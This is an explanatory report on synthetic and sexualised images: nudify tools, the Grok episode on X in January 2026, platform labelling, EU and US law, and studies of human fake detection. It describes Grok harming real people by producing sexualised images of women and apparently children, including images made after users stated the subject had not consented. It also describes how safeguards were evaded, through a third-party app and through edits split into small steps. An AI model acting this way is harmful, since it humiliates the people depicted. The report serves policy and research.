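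Developers can also build the control into the model itself, for instance by leaving sexual images out of the training data. Hawkins and colleagues expect this to have limited benefit, because the add-ons that supply a missing face can supply other missing material too. But withholding open-weight models altogether would also stop a great deal of harmless work, since about 86% of the variants they labelled by hand did not depict a real person.

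Controls on a server can fail as well. In tests by the Tech Transparency Project, the app for Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, refused to undress women in uploaded photographs. Another company's app, which sent pictures to xAI, produced a topless image. That app's developer said that he had not known Grok could do this and that he had tightened his settings.

Websites that share models can act where the original developers cannot. The hobbyist site that Hawkins and colleagues studied reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models for child sexual abuse imagery, and the researchers found no model there for realistic pictures of minors. The site also prohibited sexual pictures of real people, but its rules did not clearly prohibit models that could make them.

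Since 2 December 2026, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. Kitson (2026) reports in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that providers of AI systems must have adequate safeguards, such as abuse detection.

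*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most visited nudify sites still opened in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban began. The sites had drawn 38 million visits worldwide in October. At least two sent users' photographs to a model labelled as Qwen, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba. The sites mostly relied on users ticking a box to say they had consent, which doesn't show whether the person pictured agreed. In a test of ten sites with an AI-made photograph, none rejected it because of its content, and six produced a nude picture for free. The test can't show what the sites would do with a real person's picture, and a first-day check is weak evidence of how well the ban will work once regulators begin to enforce it.

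### Was cost the barrier?

Misleading pictures were already common before 2022, and cheapfakes, such as photos that are cropped or given a false caption, cost little or nothing to make. Since then, it has also become cheap to make a realistic picture of a particular person or thing in a scene that the forger chooses.

Cheap generation lets people make such pictures in large numbers. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) cites an estimate that Grok users made 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. At an hour per image, a retoucher would have needed about 1,500 working years to make that many.

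Private people are also common targets where a site's rules allow it. Cui and colleagues collected 24,105 sexual deepfakes posted over 41 days in early 2026 on an anonymous message board where users ask others to make them. Software identified the targets as private people in 55.8% of the items, and it was 88% accurate on a sample of 100. Earlier research found only 4.7%, but on a site that allowed only celebrities as targets, so the difference doesn't show how much the practice has shifted. A few makers supplied much of the material, and one posted 780 items. Many users were therefore still asking someone else for pictures, even though websites sold them for a dollar, perhaps because the makers did better work or because the users wanted an audience.

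The price of a fake may matter most in small private disputes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tenant thinks a forged photograph would raise his chance of winning a $1,000 claim by 20 percentage points. The forgery is worth $200 to him, ignoring the risk of being caught. He wouldn't spend $552 and two weeks on it, but he might spend $2.22 and ten minutes. Putting a false caption on a real photograph would rarely help him, because he would need to find one showing damage in a flat that looked like his. The evidence that people now reason this way comes from individual cases, such as the generated photographs in the Hubei rental dispute, not from a count.

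The consequences of being caught are no lighter now that fake pictures are cheaper to make. The mother in the Kentucky case could have used an image generator to make a picture of a prescription bottle for a few cents, but she could not have used it to put an entry in the pharmacy's files.

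## How do online platforms spread synthetic images, and what do they do to mark or remove them?

A picture made to humiliate someone or mislead the public needs an audience, unlike one forged for a lawsuit, which has to convince only one judge. It usually reaches that audience through a social media platform.

### What a platform does for a synthetic image

Platforms host synthetic images and use recommendation software to choose who sees them, mostly by predicting which posts each user will click on, answer or share. A startling picture scores well whether or not it is real. X, YouTube, TikTok and Facebook also pay some users based on how much attention their posts attract. This gives people who don't care whether they deceive anyone a reason to post startling pictures, which they can generate for cents.

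Platforms can also lead people to the tools that make these images. In June 2025 Meta sued the company behind CrushAI, a nudify app, for repeatedly getting the app's adverts past reviewers at Facebook and Instagram. On 2 December 2026, the day the EU's ban on such tools began, the European Commission asked Meta, Google Play, Apple's App Store and Google Search how they keep nudify apps from spreading through their services. The leading nudify websites drew more than six million visits from the EU in October, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

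A platform can also generate synthetic images itself, which gives it the most control because only the company that runs the generator can refuse to make a picture. A platform that hosts posts can delete them, but usually only after people have seen them. One that recommends or pays for posts can stop promoting a picture or withhold payment while leaving the picture up.

### Grok on X, January 2026

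According to *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), making and sharing a sexual deepfake of a real person used to take four steps: finding a tool, getting photographs of the target, generating the picture in private and posting it somewhere. On X, these became one step after xAI gave Grok image editing in December 2025. A user replied to a woman's photograph, tagged Grok's account and typed a request. Grok posted the altered picture in the same thread, where she and her followers could see it.

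Requests to Grok surged on 31 December, when Elon Musk shared a picture it had made of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) used an analytics company's data to count Grok's posts for their New York Times investigation, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

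The newspaper and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, separately estimated how many were sexual. Fontana and colleagues measured a narrower category several weeks later, after X had restricted the tool.

| | Period | What they examined | What they counted | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | 525,000 images posted by Grok | Sexual images of women, which two AI models picked out and people partly checked | At least 41%, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
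| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December–8 January | 20,000 of Grok's images, chosen at random | Anyone in a sexual pose, in revealing clothing such as swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual | 65%, or 3.0 million of about 4.6 million |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February–27 March | 50,041 conversations in which Grok made an image | Requests for an intimate image of a real person that Grok fulfilled, which AI flagged and a person checked | 3.05%, or 1,526 conversations |

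The January estimates differ partly because the Center included men and children. Both estimates were based on what a picture showed, so they would also have included invented people and users who had asked Grok to edit pictures of themselves.

The Center counted 101 images of children in its sample and scaled this up to an estimate of more than 23,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives this figure as a minimum, but it is a central estimate. Chance variation in the sample alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and judging whether a pictured person is a child adds more uncertainty.

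Even the lowest estimate is large by earlier standards. Conger and colleagues report that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for such material, hosted 43,000 sexual videos at its peak in 2023. Grok reached its total in nine days, although the two totals are not directly comparable because a video takes more work to make than a still image.

On 8 January X allowed only paying users to make images through Grok's account, which sharply reduced the number of images. The following week it said that nobody, including paying users, could use the account to make pictures of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. Grok then did not respond to most bikini requests but still made pictures of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new limits did not cover Grok's app and website, which kept making sexual pictures in private.

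Fontana and colleagues' data show what users asked for after these limits took effect. The researchers collected 2 million public conversations with Grok by loading the account's replies page at random times and recording the latest exchanges. Of the 1,526 cases they confirmed, 60.4% involved making clothes more revealing, 54.1% involved a change into a sexualised outfit, such as a bunny suit or a bikini, and only 5.2% were requests specifically to swap clothes for swimwear. A case could fall into several categories. Users asked Grok to undo two buttons, shorten a hem or make a fabric transparent. A filter that checks one request at a time may pass each of these edits, so the researchers recommend judging the whole conversation, including attached pictures.

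The rate of 3.05% is far below the January figures, partly because X had tightened its rules and partly because the researchers counted only cases with an explicit request and a real person. In 57 of the cases the user claimed to be the person pictured, and without those cases the rate is 2.94%. The researchers left out 1,436 conversations whose images were no longer available, perhaps because X had removed them. If all of those had been abusive, the rate would have been about 5.8%.

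The nine most active of the 839 users who made requests accounted for a fifth of the cases in this sample, or about 300. Suspending those nine accounts would have prevented these cases, assuming that their owners didn't open new ones. About 81% of the people targeted looked feminine. The researchers' software classed 23% of targets as private individuals, but it matched human judgements of who was a public figure only 52% of the time.

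### What regulators did about Grok

Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States all opened investigations. Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal case a week later, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Since March 2025, British law has required platforms to take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering illegal content such as intimate image abuse, and to remove it swiftly once they know about it. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It can also ask a court to make payment firms and advertisers withdraw from a platform.

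In October Ofcom suspended the child-protection part of its case against X, which had closed a gap in its age checks, to concentrate on illegal content. It was still gathering evidence. Reuters had found that Grok still made sexualised pictures when users stated that the subject had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Ofcom said in February 2026 that its legal powers over AI chatbots were limited. In September it told technology firms that they had weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

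The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year and reduce those risks. Vergnolle, a legal scholar, found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that Grok was part of X's service or a related system, so X had to include it. If the Commission lets companies choose which of their products to assess, the duty will do little to reduce the risks of new ones. She also cites reporting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. The Commission had not decided the case by early December 2026.

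### What a picture loses as people share it

When Grok's account posted a picture in an X thread, any reader could see that Grok had made it. Once somebody saved the picture and sent it to colleagues of the woman it showed, that information was lost.

Ordinary sharing can remove evidence of how an image was made. Cameras and editing programs store data in the file, such as the date, the device and sometimes a signed provenance record of how the picture was made. When a user uploads the file, the platform usually makes a smaller copy to show in the feed, and many platforms drop the stored data. An image of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels, reduced to 1,080 by 810, keeps about 7% of its pixels, so signs that it is synthetic, such as a warped earring or a misshapen letter, may disappear. Compression then adds patterns that can hide the traces detectors look for.

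A screenshot discards any metadata left in the image, because the phone creates a new file with a new date. The next person to post the picture writes a new caption. After a few reposts, a viewer can't trace the picture back to the first post or to the replies that exposed it as fake. Genuine photographs lose their history in the same way, which makes them easier to dismiss as fake.

Synthetic images are harder to spot in a feed, where they appear among friends' holiday photos and adverts and people may look at them for only a second or two. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) cites research in which viewers were especially poor at spotting fake videos on small screens such as phones.

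### Counting the fakes that nobody signs

Researchers could count Grok's images because a single account posted them. Elsewhere, synthetic images look like any other posts, so to count them researchers have to rely on error-prone software or on people who happen to notice them.

In 2025, Chiara Drolsbach and Nicolas Pröllochs studied about 91,000 misleading posts on X that volunteers had flagged through Community Notes, the platform's system for adding corrections. They compared the posts containing AI-made material with the rest. The AI posts tended to come from smaller accounts but were more likely to go viral, which supports the worry that a striking fake doesn't need a famous sender. But volunteers are more likely to notice posts that are already spreading, and the data exclude fakes that fooled everybody. The study also can't show what share of all pictures on X are synthetic.

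Counts of posts don't measure views either. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said on 6 January that a four-day surge in traffic had brought the highest engagement in the company's history. Bier did not mention Grok's pictures, and the timing alone does not show that they caused the surge.

### What platforms promise to label, and what they label

Meta, Google and TikTok have announced labels for AI-made media. Platforms mostly rely on users to declare that a picture is synthetic, or on a mark or provenance record that the generator put in the file. Forgers won't declare their pictures, and honest users have a reason not to either. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a paper on crediting AI in social media posts, cites 13 experiments in which people were trusted less when they disclosed that they had used AI. The generator's mark may be missing because sharing stripped it or because the picture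 came from an open-weight model that never added one.

Platforms can also put AI labels on real photographs. In 2024, photographers complained that Meta's "Made with AI" label appeared on pictures they had only retouched, and Meta changed the wording to "AI info".

In 2025 journalists at the publication Indicator posted about 500 AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled only about 30% of them. At that rate, the absence of a label is weak evidence that a picture is real. If 20 of every 100 pictures in a hypothetical feed were fake and the platform labelled six of those, 14 of the 94 unlabelled pictures would be fake. The probability that a picture is fake would therefore fall only from 20% to about 15% if it had no label.

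### Do labels change what viewers believe?

Labels slightly reduce belief in the posts that carry them. In *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues showed 7,579 Americans social media posts containing images that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as AI-made and misleading. Some people saw the post without a label, and others saw it with a label in one of several wordings. They later rated how much they believed the post's main claim.

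In the first of two experiments, a label stating that the image was AI-generated lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move a typical viewer from the middle of the unlabelled group to about its 44th percentile. A "manipulated" label lowered belief by 0.27 standard deviations, and a "false" label by 0.23. In the second experiment, a label stating that the image was AI-generated and could mislead people lowered belief the most, by 0.34.

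The "AI-generated" label did not significantly change whether people said they would share the post. Wittenberg and colleagues note that people may share something because it is funny or concerns them, not because they think it is true. Labels that warn of deception may therefore slow a fake's spread more than labels that describe how the image was made. Participants only reported what they intended to do, though, and may behave differently in a real feed.

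*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), another study of image labels, points out that those experiments can't show how labels affect honest posts, because every picture in them was fake and misleading. *Unspectacular Feed* describes an experiment that covered more cases. Labels lowered belief in false claims illustrated with AI images, but people also became more inclined to believe false claims illustrated with unlabelled, human-made images, and more doubtful of true claims illustrated with labelled AI images. Viewers seem to have taken the label as a judgment on the claim rather than a description of the picture, a mistake that would make a false caption on a genuine photograph more believable.

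According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), when only some items carry a warning, people find the rest more credible. This "implied truth effect" persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy. The finding comes from credibility warnings on disputed content, not from AI labels specifically. If AI labels have the same effect, platforms that miss about 70% of synthetic posts could be making those posts more credible.

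### Does a labelled fake still have an effect?

A viewer may accept that a recording is fake and still be swayed by it. Clark and Lewandowsky tested this with a one-minute deepfake, made with a face swap, in which an invented local official named John Carter seems to admit in a bar that he took a bribe. Viewers then rated whether Carter was guilty, from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes).

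In their second experiment, a comparison group saw a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the confession, and its average rating was −0.29. The average was 2.14 among people who saw the deepfake with no warning and 0.62 among people whom the researchers had told beforehand that this particular video was a deepfake. The warning therefore removed about 63% of the video's effect. Even participants who believed the warning still relied on what Carter had said.

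The groups were small, with 34 to 48 people each. The researchers also acknowledge that, because Carter exists only in the story, some participants may have taken his confession as a clue about the plot even though the video was fake. Viewers would have no such reason to rely on a labelled fake of a real neighbour. The size of the effect may also differ for still images, because the study used video with speech and a still image cannot include a spoken confession.

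In a study of American and Dutch viewers, deepfake videos damaged politicians' reputations even though most viewers recognized them as fake, according to PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations*. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* reports an experiment with a deepfake witness who accused someone of a crime. Warning viewers that the video was fake was no more effective when the witness's credibility was also attacked.

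Clark and Lewandowsky also put the deepfake warning on a genuine recording of the confession. The guilt rating fell from 2.18 to 1.29, so the wrong label helped a man the recording incriminated. In a later experiment, where a vegan influencer confesses to eating meat, a wrong label produced a smaller drop that was not statistically significant.

In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, an experiment with videos, warning labels didn't help viewers see the signs of manipulation for themselves. A label's effect therefore depends on whether viewers trust whoever applied it, and some may dismiss it as politically motivated.

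Sexual deepfakes often harm people even when nobody believes they are real. Everyone could see that the pictures were AI-made when Grok digitally undressed women in public threads, but the women were still humiliated, and a label would not have helped them. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, made a similar argument for banning the tools, saying that transparency and later removal were not nearly enough.

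### What the law now requires

The EU's main labelling rules, in Article 50 of the AI Act, have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of image generators must put a machine-readable mark in their output, and those who use a generator to make a deepfake must disclose it. Generators already on the market before that date had until 2 December 2026 to add the mark, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). The extension did not cover the duty to disclose deepfakes, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) in WSGR Data Advisor, another law firm's newsletter. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

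More than 180 organisations have signed a voluntary code on how to comply with the EU's AI Act, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for AI features built into the largest platforms, and national authorities handle most other systems.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act places duties on those who make or use generators, but does not require platforms to label what their users upload. Its duty to disclose deepfakes also exempts people acting in a purely personal capacity, which covers many of the users who post fakes. The Digital Services Act partly fills the gap by listing prominent marking of deepfakes among the measures that very large platforms may have to take against the risks they identify.

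In the United States, the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, but not to label synthetic ones. It also made it a crime to knowingly publish such images of identifiable people, including realistic AI-made ones, with up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a way for victims to request removal. After receiving a valid request, a platform has 48 hours to take the image down and must make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal rules.

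A 2024 audit of X by Qiwei and colleagues, cited by Fontana and colleagues, suggests why a legal deadline might matter. Reports of non-consensual sexual images led to no removals in three weeks, while copyright complaints about such images brought fast removal. Copyright law already exposed platforms to liability for ignoring complaints, and the Act now puts legal pressure behind complaints about intimate images too.

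The removal duty began four months after the Grok surge and would have covered only some of those pictures. The Act defines an intimate image by nudity or sexual acts, so a woman whom Grok had put in a bikini would have had no claim under it. Victims also have to find a picture before they can request its removal. Platforms then have 48 hours to remove it, and at January's average rate Grok would have posted almost a million more images in that time. A cropped or altered version may not count as an identical copy, so the victim might have to make a new request for each one.

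The Act does not require a platform to hear from the person who posted an image, and a platform facing a 48-hour limit has little reason to investigate a complaint. A false complaint could therefore take down a genuine and lawful picture.

Early evidence on whether legislation reduces the supply of deepfake images is discouraging. A 2026 study by Cuevas and Ribeiro found that a new US regulation had not suppressed activity on three forums where people make them. Those forums exist for that purpose, so they are a harder test of the regulation than a large platform that could lose advertisers.

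## How well can ordinary people tell a synthetic image from a real one?

Platforms correctly label only a minority of synthetic images, so viewers usually have to judge by eye. In dozens of experiments, psychologists have found accuracy ranging from no better than guessing to 85%. Much of that variation seems to come from which fakes the researchers used, and some comes from how they scored the answers.

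### Why percent correct misleads

In a typical experiment, a person views real and synthetic pictures one at a time and labels each "real" or "fake". The simplest score, the percentage of right answers, mixes the person's ability to tell the two apart (sensitivity, or d′) with any tendency to favor one answer (response bias).

Suppose, with invented figures, that Maya calls 60% of the fakes and 40% of the real photographs fake, while Tom calls 80% of the fakes and 60% of the real photographs fake. If half the pictures are fake, both of them are right 60% of the time. Their sensitivity is also similar:

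Maya: d′ = z(0.60) − z(0.40) ≈ 0.51

Tom: d′ = z(0.80) − z(0.60) ≈ 0.59

A viewer with a d′ of 0 is as likely to call a real picture fake as to call a fake one fake. For a viewer with no bias toward either answer, a d′ of 1 corresponds to about 69% correct and a d′ of 2 to about 84%.

Maya and Tom differ sharply in response bias. Psychologists usually measure it with the criterion, c:

c = −½ [z(fakes called fake) + z(real images called fake)]

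A negative c means a person leans towards answering "fake", and a positive c means they lean towards "real". Maya's c is 0 and Tom's is about −0.55. Someone with no ability to tell the pictures apart who answered "real" every time would score 50% in the experiment, and 90% if only a tenth of the pictures were fake.

Researchers often report only the share of fakes that people caught. That number means little without the share of real pictures that the same people called fake. Catching 45% of fakes is a respectable result for someone who calls only 5% of real pictures fake, but someone who also calls 45% of real pictures fake is doing no better than guessing.

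### What the pooled studies found

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) combined 56 papers covering 86,155 participants. The analysis included 137 results, 67 of which were percentages of correct answers.

| Medium | Results | Pooled accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Images | 18 | 53.2% | 42.1–64.6% |
| Video | 26 | 57.3% | 47.8–66.6% |
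| Audio | 8 | 62.1% | 38.2–83.2% |
| Text | 15 | 52.0% | 37.4–65.9% |
| All | 67 | 55.5% | 48.9–62.1% |

A confidence interval is the range of true averages that fit the data reasonably well. Every interval in the table includes 50%, so the results are consistent with guessing. They are also consistent with considerably better performance, since the interval for images runs up to 65%. "Not significantly above chance" therefore doesn't mean that people were guessing. *As good as chance*, the preprint of the same paper, goes too far when it puts performance "consistently at chance level". With so many participants, the intervals are probably wide mainly because results differed between experiments.

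Diel and colleagues also pooled 62 odds ratios, another measure of success, and got 0.64. This corresponds to a 39% chance of detecting a deepfake (0.64 divided by 1.64), or 35% for images alone. The 39% and 55.5% figures could both be right if the odds ratios mainly reflect how often people caught fakes, because viewers who tend to answer "real" miss most fakes but still get most genuine items right.

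A newer meta-analysis covers only still pictures of faces. Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, pooled 51 experiments with 13,197 people and found 56.1% accuracy, which they report as above chance. Their estimate is only three points from Diel and colleagues' estimate for still pictures, though the two findings seem to contradict each other. People were more accurate on real faces than on fake ones.

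Diel and colleagues last searched for papers in October 2024, so none of the fakes they cover were made with generators from 2025 or 2026. There is less research on the most convincing faces than the totals suggest. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) lists only nine studies that measured how accurately people detect photorealistic fake faces, and in many of them untrained people scored near chance.

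### Judging pictures at browsing speed

Most experiments ask participants to inspect images carefully, which is not how people look at a feed. In *As Good as a Coin Toss* (2024), Cooke, Edwards and colleagues asked 1,276 North Americans to scroll down a page of images and clips at their normal browsing pace, with reminders along the way. The researchers did not tell them how many items were fake or whether their answers were right. The fakes were made with publicly available tools before 2024.

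Participants were right 51.2% of the time overall and 49.4% of the time on still images. They correctly identified 64.6% of the real items but only 38.8% of those containing something synthetic. Those averages give a d′ of about 0.09, so participants' answers depended far more on their tendency to say "real" than on the item itself.

Several things lowered people's accuracy, though mostly by a few points. People correctly classified 46.6% of the images of human faces, compared with 54.7% of landscapes and 51.7% of animals. Cooke and colleagues suggest that people take in a face as a whole and so overlook small faults, whereas they examine an object part by part. They report that the gap remained after they allowed for the type of model used to make the images. The type of model could have mattered because all the synthetic faces came from adversarial networks, which were especially good at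 centred faces, while some of the other pictures came from diffusion models.

Participants correctly judged 54.5% of recordings of people speaking a language they spoke fluently, and 51.3% of recordings in languages they did not speak fluently. Removing the sound from a set of videos cut accuracy from 55.9% to 50.7%. Accuracy was 43.4% for clips that combined synthetic video with real sound, compared with 49% for wholly synthetic clips. If the same holds for still images, an edit to part of a real photograph should be harder to spot than an invented scene.

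Familiarity with deepfakes made no difference. People who described themselves as highly familiar with synthetic media were right 51.9% of the time, compared with 51.1% for those who had never encountered it.

### People against algorithms

In January 2026, a group led from the University of Florida compared how well people and software detect synthetic faces. In *Is this real?*, Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed 2,203 students 200 faces each, half of them real photographs and half generated by StyleGAN2, an adversarial network. The students rated each face from 1 (fake) to 10 (real).

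Students rated a randomly chosen real face higher than a randomly chosen fake one with an average probability of 0.53, where guessing gives 0.5. They judged 69% of the fake faces and 67% of the real ones to be real. One algorithm classified 97% of the faces correctly and another 79%.

For video, the result was reversed, and people did better than the algorithms. A separate group of 1,901 students watched 70 ten-second clips of people talking, half of them deepfakes. They scored 0.67 on the same measure and were right 63% of the time. The better of two video algorithms was right 49% of the time. It flagged 83% of the deepfakes but also 86% of the genuine clips.

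The comparison may mainly show how much software depends on earlier exposure to similar fakes, so it does not establish that machines are good at images and people at video. Earlier researchers had found the image algorithms effective at detecting traces of adversarial networks, and StyleGAN2 is such a network. Neither video algorithm had been trained on the collection that supplied the clips. The fakes were also several years old when the paper appeared.

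### Fakes from newer generators

The most relevant evidence for small disputes comes from *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026), which tested people on images without faces. The study used 200 real photographs of the kind people submit as evidence, such as dented cars, spoiled food, receipts and parcels on doorsteps. An AI model wrote a description of each photograph, and six image generators each made a picture from that description. Then 136 people without forensic training each judged ten real and ten synthetic pictures.

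Participants were right 64.8% of the time, but their accuracy varied widely by generator. They caught 93.0% of the pictures from Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Plus and 83.1% of those from Tencent's Hunyuan-Image-3.0, but only 51.0% from Black Forest Labs' Flux-2-Max and 48.5% from Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image. Tan and colleagues call the last two results indistinguishable from chance because they are close to 50%. However, participants called only 35.8% of the real photographs fake, so they were somewhat more likely to suspect Google's pictures than real ones. This gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.33, which is weak but better than guessing.

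The errors also depended on the subject. People rejected 51.3% of the genuine receipts but accepted only 29.1% of the synthetic ones. With damaged electronics, they accepted 43.1% of the fakes. Slower answers were less accurate, probably because difficult pictures take longer to judge. The fastest fifth, which took about 12 seconds, were right 72.0% of the time, and the slowest fifth, which took about two minutes, were right 60.6% of the time. People had some idea of when they were likely to be right, since accuracy rose from about 30% near the bottom of the confidence scale to 82% at the top.

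People scored much better in another test on recent fakes. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026), 1,664 adults judged portraits in a public web experiment, with an average accuracy of 85.2%. ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3 had made the fakes from real photographs in July 2025. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed nearly the same sample. It found that people in their twenties had a d′, a measure of how well they could tell real from fake, of about 2.3, and that no age group had much bias towards answering "real" or "fake".

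Kim and colleagues offer two explanations. Their task was narrow, with one kind of portrait and equal numbers of real and fake pictures, and people may also be learning what AI pictures look like, though the data can't test this second idea. The particular generators used may also have helped. Among phone users, those who said they looked at skin and surface texture scored about 4 points higher than others, and those who said they looked for a painting-like appearance scored about 2.4 points higher. Participants also saw four practice pictures with the answers, and people who enjoy such tests may be more likely to take one.

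A longer comparison suggests that the task is getting harder. Das reports in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, written for the research group Epoch AI, that American adults identified about 71% of the pictures from early versions of the generator Midjourney, but only 54% of those from models released since 2025. How well people can still tell synthetic images from real ones also depends on how often the same people mistake real photographs for synthetic ones, which the 54% doesn't measure.

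In September 2026, researchers tested people on video from that year's generators (*DF26*, 2026). The hardest generator to detect makes a clip by continuing from the opening frames of a real video, and people identified only 25.2% of its clips as fake. They also called about a quarter of the real clips fake, so they could not tell the two apart and usually answered "real". The Florida students scored a d′ of about 0.67 on older deepfake videos, so whatever advantage people had with video has vanished for at least one generator.

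Calculating d′ from each group's average rates makes the experiments easier to compare. The results differ slightly from the researchers' own, which they get by calculating d′ for each person first.

| Experiment | Fakes | Fakes called fake | Real items called fake | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues, faces | StyleGAN2 | 31% | 33% | −0.06 |
| *DF26*, hardest generator | Video continued from real frames | 25% | About 25% | About 0 |
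| Cooke and colleagues, all media | Public tools before 2024 | 39% | 35% | 0.09 |
| Tan and colleagues, hardest generator | Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 49% | 36% | 0.33 |
| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues, video | Older deepfake clips | 50% | 25% | 0.67 |
| Tan and colleagues, all generators | Six image generators | 65% | 36% | 0.76 |
| Kim and colleagues, portraits | ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 | 85% | 14% | 2.09 |

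The order has little to do with the age of the fakes. StyleGAN2 is the oldest generator in the table, yet its faces were among the hardest to spot. It had trained on the same photo collection that supplied the real faces, and Pehlivanoglu and colleagues had removed generated faces with visible faults. Tan and colleagues used the first picture that each generator produced. A careful forger would keep only the convincing images, as Pehlivanoglu and colleagues did, so the scores for evidence photographs may overstate how well the public can spot fakes.

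### Who does better

Age makes the clearest difference. In the portrait experiment, average accuracy fell from 88.5% for people in their twenties to 65.9% for those in their sixties. Accuracy fell by about 0.6 points per year of age among phone users and 0.2 among computer users. Phone users also scored 3.65 points lower on average. Since people chose their own device, the groups may differ in other ways. Cooke and colleagues found that older people did worse too, especially with sound.

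Professional experience does not necessarily make people much better at spotting synthetic images. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, tested 32 United States government intelligence analysts. Before training, the analysts were correct about 72% of the time, while members of the public had scored about 75% on the larger collection from which the test images came. Analysts with some digital forensics experience scored about 74% and those with none scored 62.7%, but each group had only about ten people.

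Super-recognisers are people who are exceptionally good at remembering and matching faces. Kamali and colleagues cite research in which neither super-recognisers nor people who work in forensics were reliably better than others at spotting modern fakes. Telling one person's face from another's is a different skill from noticing that a face belongs to nobody. Expertise in what a picture shows may be more useful. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who had worked with microscope images of tissue were better than others at spotting artificial ones. Similarly, a mechanic might notice that a dent is in the wrong place for the supposed collision.

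Pehlivanoglu and colleagues also measured their students' reasoning, mood, internet skills and several other traits. None of these traits predicted who judged faces better. Students who reasoned more analytically and used more technology did slightly better with video, but all the traits together explained only about a tenth of the variation. The contrast makes sense, because when hardly anyone can tell the pictures apart, there is little difference in skill for traits to explain.

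### Does teaching people help?

Teaching raises scores. Diel and colleagues pooled 15 results from experiments that tried to improve detection and found 65.1% accuracy, with an interval from 55.2% to 74.5%. Besides teaching, the experiments tried AI assistance and exaggerating the flaws in fakes to make them easier to notice. Stockner and colleagues found 62.2% accuracy in similar experiments with faces. Neither figure shows whether people got better at telling real images from fake ones or only became more suspicious.

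In Kamali and colleagues' experiment with the analysts, an expert gave a 30-minute talk with 50 AI-generated pictures and seven real ones. The talk covered faults in anatomy, style, the way objects work, physics and social setting. Each analyst judged one set of 40 pictures before the talk and a different set of 40 after it. Half of the analysts saw the two sets in the reverse order.

Analysts who had not yet had the training were 72% accurate on set A and 68% on set B. Those who had were 78% and 73% accurate, so the training improved accuracy by 5 or 6 points. Kamali and colleagues report a gain of 9 points, but that is the difference between one group's 10-point improvement and the other's 1-point improvement, and it mostly reflects set A being easier. They also attribute the gain mainly to real photographs, but comparing trained and untrained analysts on the same set gives a gain of about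 8 points on fakes and 3 on real photographs.

Their main conclusion still holds after the correction. The analysts' d′ rose by 0.36, while their bias shifted towards "fake" by 0.12, which is small enough to be chance. Practice alone is unlikely to explain the improvement, since the untrained people in Tan and colleagues' experiment did no better on their last five pictures than on their first five. The analysts' comments also became more specific after the talk. One wrote "chair seats don't levitate, usually", whereas earlier comments were things like "fingers".

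Other courses have made people more suspicious of real images as well as fake ones. Kamali and colleagues describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2025), who taught people to spot faces made by generative adversarial networks, either by pointing out faults or by showing how the software makes a face. Participants' accuracy rose by nearly 20 percentage points on fakes but fell by 5 points on real faces. Similar training for crowdworkers and super-recognisers had the same side effect. The analysts may have avoided it because their talk included genuine photographs with compression and focus faults, to show that a flaw does not prove a picture was made by AI.

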